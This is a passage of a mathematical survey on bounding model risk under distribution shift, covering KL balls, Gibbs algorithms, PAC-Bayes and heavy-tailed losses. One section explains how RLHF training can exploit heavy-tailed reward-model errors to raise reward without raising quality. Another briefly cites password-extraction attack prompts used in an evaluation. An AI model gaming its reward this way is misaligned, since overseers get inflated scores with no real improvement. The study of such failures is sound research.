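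The formulas also have this freedom because they are identities. For each $Q$, the difference $D(Q\|P)-D(Q\|P^*)$ is $E_Q[\ell]/\beta$ minus a constant, so anyone who can compute it already knows the risk under $Q$. The formulas give a bound only when a divergence is bounded separately. For instance, dropping $D(Q\|P^*)$ and replacing $D(Q\|P)$ with the radius recovers the shift bound.

The journal version offers a bound that needs only one divergence:

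$$\left|E_Q[\ell]-E_{P^*}[\ell]\right|\le\sqrt{2\sigma_*^2\,D(Q\|P^*)},$$

where $\sigma_*^2$ is a sub-Gaussian constant for the loss under $P^*$. A loss in $[0,1]$ always has the constant 1/4. In the example this gives 10.3 percentage points, compared with an actual difference of 7.3. Zou and colleagues state that the loss is sub-Gaussian under the worst-case distribution in general, but this fails for an exponential loss, which stays exponential when tilted.

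In *The Method of Gaps*, Perlaza and Zou (2024) point out a connection with hypothesis testing. Suppose we test $P^*$ against $P$ by adding up log-likelihood ratios, but the data come from a third distribution $Q$. Each observation then contributes $D(Q\|P)-D(Q\|P^*)$ on average. A high risk under $Q$ therefore means that data from $Q$ resemble the worst case more than they resemble the test data.

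### When the worst case uses the whole budget

Theorem 4.1 of the conference paper describes the solution as the tilted distribution whose divergence from $P$ equals the radius. Zou and colleagues then argue that a solution exists for every bounded loss, because the loss's log-moment generating function is finite everywhere. A solution does exist, but past saturation the solution no longer has the form given in the theorem.

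For example, a radius of 3.5 nats is past saturation for the 5% classifier, so no temperature satisfies the theorem's condition. The distributions that reach the maximum error rate give no weight to correct answers, but the paper's Lemma 4.2 requires the worst case to give positive weight to everything that has positive weight under $P$.

The journal version avoids the problem by explicitly requiring that a suitable $\beta$ exist. It also requires the loss to be separable, meaning that it exceeds some constant with positive probability and falls below the same constant with positive probability. If the loss were constant, every distribution in the ball would solve the constrained problem, but only $P$ would solve the penalised one. The journal version describes a one-to-one correspondence between temperatures and radii, which holds only up to saturation.

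### Average loss on a finite test set

The worst-case risk is an expected value, and the average loss on $n$ new data points can exceed it by chance. The journal version calls a model $(\delta,\epsilon)$-robust to a distribution if its average loss on $n$ independent points reaches $\delta$ with probability at most $\epsilon$. For data from the worst case $P^*$ and a threshold $\delta$ above its risk, Zou and colleagues prove that this probability is at most

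$$\exp\left(-n\,D(P^{\delta}\|P^*)\right),$$

where $P^{\delta}$ is $P$ tilted further, until its risk is $\delta$. In the example with a worst-case error rate of 17.3%, consider the chance of seeing an error rate of 25% or more. The divergence is 0.0188 nats, so the chance is at most 15% on 100 test points and less than one in a hundred million on 1,000.

For all other distributions in the ball, they give only the Markov's inequality bound $R(\rho)/\delta$, which does not improve with $n$ and is 69% in the example. This is much weaker than necessary for the zero-one loss. Every distribution in the ball has an error rate of at most 17.3%, and a lower error rate can only make 25 errors in 100 less likely, so the 15% applies to the whole ball.

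### Two datasets and the generalisation gap

A dataset of $n$ points defines an empirical distribution, which gives each point weight $1/n$. The expected loss under this distribution is the average loss on the dataset, so applying the general formula to two empirical distributions gives the exact difference between a model's average losses on the two datasets. The reference distribution has to cover both datasets, and Zou and colleagues suggest using the pooled data.

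Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 training points and 100 errors on 1,000 test points, with no point in both sets. Each empirical distribution is $\log2$ nats from the pooled one, so these two divergences cancel in the formula for the change in loss. At $\beta=1$, the divergence from the tilted pooled distribution is 0.764 nats for the training set and 0.714 nats for the test set. The difference of 0.05 equals the difference in error rates. Each of these divergences is $\log2+\psi(1)$ minus the dataset's error rate, so computing them requires already knowing the error rates.

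Now let one of the two distributions be the true $P$ and the other the empirical distribution $\hat P_S$ of a training set $S$. The difference in risk is then the generalisation gap, the amount by which the expected loss on new data from $P$ exceeds the average training loss. There is no shift here, and the gap arises only because the sample is finite and the model was fitted to it. Lemma 7.1 of the conference paper takes $P$ as the reference:

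$$E_P[\ell]-E_{\hat P_S}[\ell]=\beta\left(D(\hat P_S\|P^*)-D(\hat P_S\|P)-D(P\|P^*)\right).$$

The proof assumes that the empirical distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. This holds for discrete data, but under a continuous distribution each data point has probability zero, so both $D(\hat P_S\|P^*)$ and $D(\hat P_S\|P)$ are infinite and their difference is undefined.

The general formula still works with a reference that covers both distributions. Let $M$ be an equal mixture of $P$ and $\hat P_S$, an option that Zou and colleagues mention for arbitrary pairs. For continuous data each component is exactly $\log2$ nats from $M$. These terms cancel again, leaving

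$$E_P[\ell]-E_{\hat P_S}[\ell]=\beta\left(D(\hat P_S\|M^*)-D(P\|M^*)\right),$$

where $M^*$ is $M$ tilted by the loss. The price is that the reference now depends on both the unknown $P$ and the sample.

### The same principle over models

A learning algorithm turns a training set $S$ into a model $W$, possibly with some randomness. The Gibbs principle applies to the choice of model as well. Write $L_S(w)$ for the average training loss of model $w$ and $L_P(w)$ for its risk under $P$. Let $\Pi_0$ be a reference distribution over models that favours some of them before any data arrive. Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization*, study the problem of choosing a distribution $\Pi$ over models to minimise

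$$E_\Pi[L_S(W)]+\tau\,D(\Pi\|\Pi_0),$$

where $\tau>0$ is a temperature. The solution $\Pi_S$ is again a tilted distribution, but with a minus sign in the exponent: $d\Pi_S/d\Pi_0$ is proportional to $e^{-L_S(w)/\tau}$. Drawing a model from $\Pi_S$ is the Gibbs algorithm.

| | Worst-case data distribution | Gibbs algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The model | The training set |
| Tilted | The distribution $P$ of data points | The distribution $\Pi_0$ of models |
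| Exponent | $+\ell/\beta$ | $-L_S/\tau$ |
| Weight moves towards | Data points with high loss | Models with low training loss |
| Problem solved | Maximise expected loss minus $\beta$ times divergence | Minimise expected training loss plus $\tau$ times divergence |
| Normalising constant | Infinite if the upper tail of the loss is too heavy | At most 1 for a non-negative loss |

The sign also affects whether a solution exists. Since $e^{-L_S/\tau}$ never exceeds 1 for a non-negative loss, the Gibbs algorithm exists at every temperature when $\Pi_0$ is a probability distribution and the training loss is finite. Perlaza and colleagues also allow references whose total weight is not 1, and for these the Gibbs algorithm may not exist. For example, if the reference gives weight 1 to each of infinitely many models, then under zero-one loss each model would have weight at least $e^{-1/\tau}$, so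 the weights would have an infinite sum and could not be normalised.

### Mutual and lautum information

Averaging the generalisation gap over training sets and over the algorithm's randomness gives the generalisation error, $E[L_P(W)-L_S(W)]$. It depends on how strongly the chosen model depends on the particular sample. Mutual information measures this dependence as the average divergence of the model distribution after training from its average over training sets, $P_W$. Lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards) reverses the arguments:

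$$I(W;S)=E_S\!\left[D(P_{W|S}\|P_W)\right],\qquad I_{\mathrm{laut}}(W;S)=E_S\!\left[D(P_W\|P_{W|S})\right].$$

For the Gibbs algorithm, the generalisation error is exactly $\tau$ times their sum. To see why, add the two definitions. The terms in $\log P_W$ cancel, because $W$ has the same distribution whether we draw it together with $S$ or independently of $S$. What remains is the average of $\log P_{W|S}$ over matched pairs, where $S$ is the model's own training set, minus its average over independent pairs. For the Gibbs algorithm, $\log P_{W|S}$ is $-L_S(W)/\tau$ plus a term that depends only on $W$ and a term that depends only on $S$, and these cancel too. This leaves

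$$\tau\left(I(W;S)+I_{\mathrm{laut}}(W;S)\right)=E_{\text{independent}}[L_S(W)]-E_{\text{matched}}[L_S(W)].$$

For a model trained on other data, $S$ serves as fresh test data, so the first term on the right is the expected risk $E[L_P(W)]$. The second is the expected training loss.

For example, an algorithm is given the result of one toss of a fair coin and must predict the next, with a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction. With equal prior weights and $\tau=1$, the Gibbs algorithm predicts the observed side with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.731$. Its expected training loss is 0.269 and its true risk is 0.5, so the generalisation error is 0.231. The mutual information is 0.111 nats and the lautum information is 0.120 nats, which also add up to 0.231.

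Zou and colleagues credit Aminian and colleagues (2021) with the formula for reference measures that are probability distributions, and re-derive it from the worst-case measure. Their proof requires independent data points, while the derivation above requires only that the training set and test set have the same distribution.

The journal version also gives an exact expression for the generalisation error of any algorithm. Zou and colleagues use it to derive an upper bound equal to a constant factor times the sum of mutual and lautum information. A suitable Gibbs algorithm attains this bound. However, for a given loss, no single factor makes the bound hold for all algorithms. An algorithm that repeats the observed side of the coin with probability 51% has a generalisation error of 0.01, while the sum of the two informations is 0.0004 nats. The factor must therefore be at least 25, compared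 with 1 at $\tau=1$. It is larger because, when dependence is weak, the error shrinks in proportion to the dependence and the information in proportion to its square.

### The method of gaps

Perlaza and Zou collect these derivations into one procedure. A data-driven gap is the change in a fixed model's expected loss when the data distribution changes, which is the case treated at the start of this section. An algorithm-driven gap is the change in expected loss on a fixed dataset when the distribution over models changes. Changing the sign of the exponent in the earlier identity gives its exact form:

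$$E_\Pi[L_S]-E_{\Pi_S}[L_S]=\tau\left(D(\Pi\|\Pi_S)+D(\Pi_S\|\Pi_0)-D(\Pi\|\Pi_0)\right).$$

The generalisation error can be written as an average of either kind of gap. The first method fixes the model, compares $P$ with the training sample, and then averages over models. The second fixes the dataset, compares models trained on other data with models trained on it, and then averages over datasets. The second method does not need independent data points.

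Perlaza and Zou derive exact formulas because many existing upper bounds are not guaranteed to be tight in a given application. They note that their formulas are not computational shortcuts and do not directly supply new training objectives. An exact formula shows which quantities a bound has to control, but estimating the divergences in it is usually no easier than estimating the risk.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

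PAC-Bayes bounds (the first part stands for "probably approximately correct") do control one of these divergences. They apply the inequality behind the shift bound to distributions over models. For any function $f$ of the model and any $\Pi$,

$$E_\Pi[f]\le D(\Pi\|\Pi_0)+\log E_{\Pi_0}[e^f].$$

Choose $f(w)=\lambda(L_P(w)-L_S(w))$ and suppose the loss lies in $[0,1]$. For each fixed model, Hoeffding's lemma limits the average of $e^f$ over training sets of $n$ independent points to $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$. If $\Pi_0$ does not depend on the training data, the same limit holds after averaging over $\Pi_0$. By Markov's inequality, $E_{\Pi_0}[e^f]$ then exceeds $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ over training sets, every $\Pi$ satisfies

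$$E_\Pi[L_P]\le E_\Pi[L_S]+\frac{D(\Pi\|\Pi_0)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

The bound holds for all $\Pi$ at once, so we can choose $\Pi$ after seeing the data. The Gibbs algorithm with $\tau=1/\lambda$ is the choice that minimises the right side. We must fix $\lambda$ before seeing the data.

With 10,000 training points, $\delta=0.05$, $\lambda=800$ and a learned distribution whose KL divergence from the reference is 5 nats, the last two terms add up to $0.01+0.01=0.02$. If the average training error is 5%, the true error rate under $P$ is at most 7%, with 95% confidence. We can compute this divergence, unlike the one in the shift bound, because we choose both $\Pi$ and $\Pi_0$.

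A PAC-Bayes bound of this kind does not cover a shift because it bounds the risk under the training distribution, but it can be combined with the worst-case bound. For example, if it certifies an error rate of at most 7% for the classifier that draws a model from $\Pi$ for each prediction, then the exact worst-case calculation for the zero-one loss gives an error rate of at most 20.9% under any distribution within 0.1 nats of $P$. Most of the increase from the 5% training error to 20.9% comes from the allowed shift.

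Perlaza and Zou distinguish such guarantees, which hold with high probability over training sets, from guarantees in expectation. *On the Generalization for Transfer Learning* (2022) traces a well-known bound in expectation to Russo and Zou, who connected mutual information with generalisation, and to Xu and Raginsky, who extended this to general learning problems. Under this bound, the generalisation error is at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2I(W;S)/n}$ if the loss of every model is sub-Gaussian with constant $\sigma^2$ under $P$. In the coin example, with $n=1$ and $\sigma^2=1/4$, the bound is 0.236, close to the exact value of 0.231.

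### One bound for a finite sample and a shift

Suppose a model is trained on data from $P$ and applied to data from $Q$. We want to bound $E[L_Q(W)-L_S(W)]$, the expected target risk minus the expected training loss. Masiha, Gohari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification*, bound both sources of error with a single divergence.

Let $Z_i$ be the $i$-th training point, and compare two joint distributions of a model and a data point. In the first, the pair is $(W,Z_i)$, so the model depends on the point. In the second, the model has the same distribution $P_W$, but the point comes independently from $Q$. The density ratio of the first to the second is a product of two factors, one for the dependence between model and point and one for the change from $Q$ to $P$. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

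$$D(P_{W,Z_i}\|P_W\otimes Q)=I(W;Z_i)+D(P\|Q),$$

where $P_W\otimes Q$ denotes the independent pair.

Now assume that for every model $w$ the loss is sub-Gaussian with the same constant $\sigma^2$ under $Q$. The change-of-measure inequality with $f=\lambda(L_Q(w)-\ell(w,z))$ gives

$$\lambda\,E\!\left[L_Q(W)-\ell(W,Z_i)\right]\le I(W;Z_i)+D(P\|Q)+\frac{\sigma^2\lambda^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $\lambda$, choosing the best $\lambda$ and averaging over the $n$ training points leads to

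$$E[L_Q(W)-L_S(W)]\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\sigma^2\left(I(W;Z_i)+D(P\|Q)\right)}.$$

For independent training points, the $n$ values of $I(W;Z_i)$ add up to at most $I(W;S)$. Since the square root is concave, the right side is at most

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2\left(\frac{I(W;S)}{n}+D(P\|Q)\right)}.$$

When $P=Q$, this is the bound of Xu and Raginsky. Lemma 6 of *Learning Algorithm Generalization Error Bounds via Auxiliary Distributions* (2022) instead bounds the ordinary generalisation error and the effect of the shift separately, then adds the two bounds. The table compares the two approaches for a loss in $[0,1]$, with $I(W;S)=20$ nats at every sample size and $D(P\|Q)=0.02$ nats. The separate version uses a square-root bound for each part.

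| Training points | $I(W;S)/n$ | Joint bound | Sum of separate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.332 | 0.416 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.200 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.105 | 0.132 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

More training data cannot reduce the bound below 0.1, because it only provides more information about $P$. *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning* (2020), which gives a similar bound using the mutual information of individual samples, also notes that the divergence term remains as $n$ grows. Masiha and colleagues conclude that it is enough to keep $I(W;S)$ near $n\,D(P\|Q)$, which happens at 1,000 points in the table. Limited overfitting then matters little compared with the shift.

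The joint bound uses $D(P\|Q)$, the divergence of the training distribution from the target distribution. A KL ball limits $D(Q\|P)$ instead, and a limit on one does not limit the other. Suppose 10% of the target data are inputs of a kind absent from $P$ and the rest follow $P$. Then $D(Q\|P)$ is infinite, but $D(P\|Q)=\log(1/0.9)=0.105$ nats. For a loss in $[0,1]$, the joint bound allows the shift alone to add up to 0.23, although the true increase cannot exceed 0.1. If the target data instead leave out something that has positive probability under $P$, such as the day photographs in the earlier example, then $D(P\|Q)$ is infinite and $D(Q\|P)$ can be finite.

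If we know only a radius $\rho$ for $D(Q\|P)$, we can bound the two sources of error separately. We use the mutual-information bound for the error from the training sample, and any bound from the earlier sections, including the exact worst case, for the shift. We then need the sub-Gaussian condition under $P$ instead of under the target distribution $Q$, as the joint bound requires. We cannot check the condition under $Q$ on training data unless the loss is bounded.

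The joint bound also holds only on average over training sets. Masiha and colleagues prove a high-probability version in which the Rényi divergence of order 2, $D_2(P\|Q) = \log E_Q[(dP/dQ)^2]$, replaces the KL divergence. They apply it to the algorithm that picks the model with the lowest training loss. If the dependence between model and sample is limited, the bound on how much worse this model is than the best one for $Q$ approaches $2\sqrt{2\sigma^2D_2(P\|Q)}$ as $n$ grows. The factor of 2 outside the root arises because the shift can make the chosen model look too good and the best model look too bad.

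They also derive a sharper bound that does not need the sub-Gaussian condition. It is the largest gap that any joint distribution of a model and one training point can produce when their mutual information is at most $I(W;S)/n$. Finding it is a rate-distortion problem, a standard problem in data compression that a known algorithm solves numerically. For the fair coin, the bound is exactly 0.231. But the calculation requires both $P$ and $Q$, or a further maximisation over them.

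### Other divergences

The usual reason to use another divergence is that the KL divergence can be infinite. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on Transfer Generalization Gap Based on Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2020) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with a mixture of the two. For an equal mixture, it never exceeds $\log2$, even when the two distributions have no data points in common.

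Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Error of f-Divergence Stabilized Algorithms via Duality*, extend the Gibbs algorithm to $f$-divergences. Such a divergence is the average of $f(d\Pi/d\Pi_0)$ under $\Pi_0$, for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and $f(x)=x\log x$ gives the KL divergence. If $f$ is strictly convex and differentiable and a suitable constant $c$ exists, the best distribution over models has the density ratio

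$$\frac{d\Pi_S}{d\Pi_0}(w)=(f')^{-1}\!\left(-\frac{c+L_S(w)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $c$ makes the total probability equal to 1. The choice of $f$ decides how quickly weight falls as training loss rises. For KL divergence, the decline is exponential. With $f(x)=-\log x$, which reverses the arguments of the KL divergence, the ratio is $\tau/(c+L_S(w))$, so poor models keep more weight. With $f(x)=(x-1)^2/2$ the ratio falls linearly, and it stays positive for all models only if $\tau$ exceeds the difference between the highest training loss and the average under $\Pi_0$.

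The generalisation error is again exactly $\tau$ times the average of $f'(d\Pi_S/d\Pi_0)$ over matched pairs of model and training set, minus $\tau$ times its average over independent pairs. As before, this holds because $f'$ of the density ratio is minus the training loss divided by $\tau$, plus a constant for each dataset. Daunas and colleagues find $c$ by minimising a convex function of one variable. Evaluating that function still requires averaging over all models the reference allows, which is impractical for a large neural network without approximation.

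Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, extend these results to a related question in which the data distribution does not change. They bound how much the lowest achievable risk rises when a predictor sees a degraded input, such as a blurred photograph, instead of the original. Their bounds use Rényi and Jensen–Shannon divergences and Sibson's mutual information, a related measure of dependence. The sub-Gaussian constant may vary with the value to be predicted, and in some of their examples the new bounds are lower than the one based on ordinary mutual information.

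In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, Futami and Fujisawa (2026) study data that depend on the learner's earlier choices, as when a recommendation system receives feedback only on the items it shows. Their proof uses two possible observations in each round and a fair coin that decides which one the learner sees. The average gap between the losses on the unseen and seen observations is small if the losses carry little information about the coin. Both observations have the same distribution given the past, so the result covers adaptive data collection but not a target distribution different from the one the learner has been sampling.

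## Heavy tails, unseen inputs and rare failures

A KL budget gives no useful bound when the loss has a heavy upper tail or when the new data include inputs that $P$ rules out. It also doesn't limit failures too rare to affect the average loss. Other sets of distributions can handle these cases, but each gets its bound by excluding some shifts that a KL ball allows.

### Why a heavy tail makes the worst case infinite

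Hu and Hong prove that the worst-case risk is finite exactly when $E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]$ is finite for some positive $\lambda$. Otherwise it is infinite at every positive radius. Finiteness follows from the shift bound. To prove the infinite case, they truncate the loss and show that the worst-case risk of the truncated loss grows without limit as the truncation level rises.

A Pareto loss shows the mechanism. Suppose $P(\ell>x)=x^{-3}$ for $x\ge1$, so that the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75. To construct $Q$, leave a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data as it is and draw the remaining share $\varepsilon$ from the part of $P$ where the loss exceeds $x$. That part, taken alone, is $\log(1/P(\ell>x))=3\log x$ nats from $P$. Because the KL divergence is convex in $Q$, the mixture is at most $3\varepsilon\log x$ nats from $P$, and choosing $\varepsilon=\rho/(3\log x)$ keeps it in the ball.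 The average loss beyond $x$ is $1.5x$, so the mean rises by

$$\varepsilon\,(1.5x-1.5)=\frac{\rho\,(x-1)}{2\log x}.$$

The share of data that moves shrinks like $1/\log x$, but the distance it moves grows like $x$. With a radius of 0.1 nats:

| Threshold x | Share of data moved | Increase in the mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.72% | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.48% | 7.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3,619 |

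For any loss, this construction gains roughly $x/\log(1/P(\ell>x))$ units of loss per nat. For an exponential loss with mean 1, this ratio is 1 at every $x$, so moving data further out doesn't increase the gain per nat. For a lognormal loss, the ratio grows without limit, even though all its ordinary moments are finite. In general, if every exponential moment is infinite, then for any $c>0$ there are arbitrarily large $x$ with $P(\ell>x)>e^{-cx}$. The gain per nat at those points exceeds $1/c$, so it has no upper bound, since $c$ can be arbitrarily small.

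A finite test set always has a highest loss, so a worst case computed from the test set alone is finite even when the worst case for the underlying distribution is infinite.

Hu and Hong extend the result to other distances. Suppose $D_M$ is a distance between distributions and $B(D_M)\le D$ for some increasing function $B$ with $B(y)>0$ for $y>0$. The ball of radius $\eta$ in $D_M$ then contains the KL ball of radius $B(\eta)$, so its worst-case risk is also infinite for a heavy-tailed loss. They take $B(y)=y^2$ for the Hellinger distance and $B(y)=2y^2$ for total variation and the Prokhorov metric, and they list the Kolmogorov and Lévy metrics among other examples. A total variation ball of radius 0.01 therefore contains every distribution within a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats of $P$.

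These distances fail more often than KL divergence does. Moving 1% of the data changes total variation by at most 0.01, however improbable the destination is under $P$, so the worst-case mean over a total variation ball is infinite for every loss with no upper bound, including a Gaussian one. The other distances on the list have the same weakness because each is small whenever total variation is small.

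### Heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward

The same calculation applies to language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model scores the language model's responses, and training raises the average score minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. Here $P$ is the original model's distribution over responses, $Q$ is the trained model's, and the reward replaces the loss.

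Suppose the reward is the sum of a response's true quality and an error that is independent of quality under $P$. If the error has a Pareto tail, the trained model can give 0.24% of its probability to responses with very large errors, as in the last row of the table. The average reward then rises by thousands, while the divergence from $P$ is at most 0.1 nats. Because quality is independent of the error, those responses are no better on average than the others, so average quality stays the same.

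Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso published this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They also prove that with light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty lets the optimal model reach arbitrarily high true quality. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails. Their negative result concerns which models exist within a KL limit, not whether training would find one. An upper bound on the reward rules out the infinite case, but a very high bound still allows a large gain from errors alone.

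### Inputs that the reference distribution rules out

As in the earlier example, $D(Q\|P)$ is infinite when the new data include inputs absent from $P$, even if these make up only 1% of the data and the rest follow $P$. But if the loss is in $[0,1]$, these inputs can raise the risk by at most 0.01. The classifier's error rate would rise from 5% to at most $0.99\times5\%+1\%=5.95\%$.

The infinity comes from the density ratio, which takes no account of the loss. Giving the new inputs a tiny probability $\delta$ under $P$ makes the divergence finite, but the resulting bound depends heavily on $\delta$:

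| Probability of the new inputs under P | D(Q‖P) in nats | KL worst-case error rate | Highest possible error rate under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.08 | 16.0% | 5.95% |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.22 | 24.7% | 5.95% |
| $10^{-100}$ | 2.25 | 87.4% | 5.95% |
| 0 | Infinite | 100% | 5.95% |

No realistic test set could distinguish these values of $\delta$, and the effect on the classifier is the same in every row. Smoothing the reference distribution to avoid an infinite divergence therefore replaces the infinity with an arbitrary number.

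It is better to treat the new inputs separately. Any $Q$ splits into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ and a part on inputs that $P$ rules out. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the second part, and suppose the first part, rescaled to a probability distribution, lies within $\rho$ nats of $P$. If the loss never exceeds $b$, then

$$E_Q[\ell]\le(1-\varepsilon)\,R(\rho)+\varepsilon\,b.$$

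With 1% new inputs and a radius of 0.1 nats for the rest, the bound for the classifier is $0.99\times17.3\%+1\%=18.1\%$. This calculation requires a limit on the share of new inputs, but no knowledge of how the model behaves on them. If the loss has no upper limit, the second term is infinite, and a finite bound has to use some relation between the new inputs and the old ones.

### Small divergence, large change in a deep quantile

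A failure that occurs once in a million inputs contributes one millionth of its size to the average loss, so even a large change in its size may barely affect the average. A quantile measures the size of rare failures directly. The one-in-$N$ quantile is the loss that one input in $N$ exceeds, and it indicates how bad the worst of $N$ inputs is likely to be.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that two distributions can be almost identical in KL divergence and Wasserstein distance while their one-in-$N$ quantiles differ by any chosen amount $\Delta$. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Their proof starts with scores from an exponential distribution $P$ with mean 1, whose one-in-$N$ quantile is $\log N$. They then form $Q$ by replacing a share $2/N$ of $P$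 with a copy of $P$ shifted upwards by $\log N+\Delta$. At least two in $N$ scores from $Q$ exceed $\log N+\Delta$, so the one-in-$N$ quantile of $Q$ is also above $\log N+\Delta$.

Below $\log N+\Delta$, the density ratio is $1-2/N$. Above it, the ratio is at most $1+2e^\Delta$, and $Q$ gives that region a probability of at most $3/N$. This leads to

$$D(Q\|P)\le\frac3N\log(1+2e^\Delta),\qquad W_1(P,Q)\le\frac{2(\log N+\Delta)}{N}.$$

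When $N$ is one million and $\Delta=10$, the divergence is at most 0.000032 nats and the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.000048. The mean rises from 1 to 1.000048, but the one-in-a-million quantile rises from 13.8 to more than 23.8.

A KL constraint can still give useful bounds on quantiles. Hu and Hong show that the worst-case quantile over a KL ball is an ordinary quantile of $P$ at a stricter level. That level comes from the earlier calculation for error rates. At 0.1 nats, an event can reach a probability of 5% only if it has at least 0.27% under $P$, so the worst-case 95th percentile is the 99.73rd percentile under $P$. For the Pareto loss, the 95th percentile is 2.7 under $P$ and 7.2 in the worst case, even though the worst-case mean is infinite.

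But the stricter level becomes extreme for deep quantiles. When $N\rho$ is large, the worst-case one-in-$N$ quantile is the loss that $P$ exceeds with probability

$$\bar p\approx\frac1N\,e^{-(N\rho+1)}.$$

The effect of the constraint therefore depends on the radius multiplied by $N$. For the exponential loss and $N$ equal to one million, a radius of 0.1 nats allows the quantile to rise from 13.8 to about 100,015. Keeping every event with a probability of one in ten million under $P$ below one in a million under $Q$ requires a radius of at most 0.0000014 nats. By the earlier rule of thumb from Stein's lemma, detecting a shift of that size with an error probability of one in a thousand takes about five million observations.

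Schwarzer and Niekum study a method for forecasting a model's worst failures after deployment. It scores each evaluation input by how close the model comes to failing, then extends a straight line through the highest scores. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret when given prompts designed to extract it. The average squared forecast error, measured on log-probabilities, rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others. Because the deployment attacks were absent from the evaluation data, this shift had infinite KL divergence and also affected the tail. Their theoretical construction shows that the forecast error can be large even when the divergence is small.

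### Rényi and χ² balls

One way to obtain a finite bound for a heavy-tailed loss is to penalise large density ratios more strongly. With $r=dQ/dP$, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the variance of the ratio under $P$:

$$\chi^2(Q\|P)=E_P[(r-1)^2].$$

The change in risk is the covariance of $r$ and $\ell$ under $P$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every $Q$ with $\chi^2(Q\|P)\le\eta$ satisfies

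$$E_Q[\ell]\le E_P[\ell]+\sqrt{\eta\,V},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the loss under $P$. The bound is exact as long as the ratio $1+(\ell-E_P[\ell])\sqrt{\eta/V}$ is never negative, because this ratio then defines a distribution that attains it. The worst-case ratio thus grows linearly with the loss, whereas under a KL budget it grows exponentially. For the Pareto loss and $\eta=0.1$, the worst-case mean is $1.5+\sqrt{0.075}=1.77$.

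If the loss has infinite variance, the χ² worst case is infinite too. Rényi divergences of higher order then help. For a non-negative loss and an order $\alpha>1$, Hölder's inequality gives

$$E_Q[\ell]\le e^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}D_\alpha(Q\|P)}\left(E_P\!\left[\ell^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}\right]\right)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}},\qquad D_\alpha(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log E_P[r^\alpha].$$

The Rényi divergence of order 2 corresponds to the χ² divergence, since $D_2=\log(1+\chi^2)$, and requires a finite second moment. The divergence of order 4 requires only a finite moment of order 4/3. As the Rényi order falls towards 1, where the divergence becomes the KL divergence, the order of the required moment grows without limit.

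These bounds are finite because the balls exclude shifts that make a rare event much more common. Raising the probability of an event from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a KL divergence of 0.006 nats but a χ² divergence of almost exactly 1. A χ² ball of radius 0.1 excludes this shift, so its bound does not apply to data after the shift.

Hu and Hong note that $D\le\log(1+\chi^2)$, so a KL bound at radius $\log(1+\eta)$ also covers the χ² ball of radius $\eta$. The KL bound can be quite loose for that ball. For the 5% classifier and $\eta=0.1$, it is about 17%, while the exact χ² worst case is 11.9%.

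A χ² ball also bounds extreme quantiles more tightly than a KL ball. Under any distribution in the χ² ball, an event with probability $p$ under $P$ has probability at most $p+\sqrt{\eta p(1-p)}$. For the exponential loss and $\eta=0.1$, the worst-case one-in-a-million quantile is about 25, compared with 100,015 for a KL radius of 0.1 nats.

### Capped density ratios

A stricter condition requires the density ratio to satisfy $dQ/dP\le c$ at every point, for some $c\ge1$, so no data point can become more than $c$ times as likely. To maximise the expected loss, we set the ratio to $c$ on the worst $1/c$ share of the data and to 0 on the rest. The maximum is the average loss in that worst share, which is the conditional value-at-risk at level $1-1/c$.

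This requires only a finite mean. With a cap of $c$, the worst case for the Pareto loss is $1.5\,c^{1/3}$, which is 1.89 at $c = 2$ and 4.07 at $c = 20$. For the zero-one loss, it is $c$ times the error rate, up to 100%. The earlier shift towards night photographs needs a cap of 2.5, which gives a bound of 12.5%, half the KL bound.

A cap also bounds extreme quantiles. Since no event becomes more than $c$ times as likely, the one-in-$N$ quantile under $Q$ is at most the one-in-$cN$ quantile under $P$. For the exponential loss, the quantile therefore rises by at most $\log c$, or 3.0 for a cap of 20. Schwarzer and Niekum use a weaker condition for the same purpose. They require only that, for scores above some threshold, the probability of exceeding the score grows by at most a factor of $c$.

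The cap is hard to justify. It applies to every subgroup, however small, so if a kind of input goes from 0.1% to 3% of the data, the cap must be at least 30. The bound then allows any other kind of input to become 30 times as likely. A cap also excludes all new inputs, just as a KL ball does.

Hu and Hong suggest combining the two conditions by adding lower and upper limits on the density ratio to the KL ball. With an upper limit $c$ alone, maximising the Lagrangian at each data point gives the ratio

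$$r=\min\{c,\;e^{(\ell-\nu)/\beta}\},$$

where the constant $\nu$ makes the average ratio equal to 1. The worst case is an exponential tilt that stops rising once it reaches the cap, so its mean is finite whenever the mean under $P$ is. Hu and Hong expected that calculating the worst case under such limits might require simulation.

### Wasserstein balls

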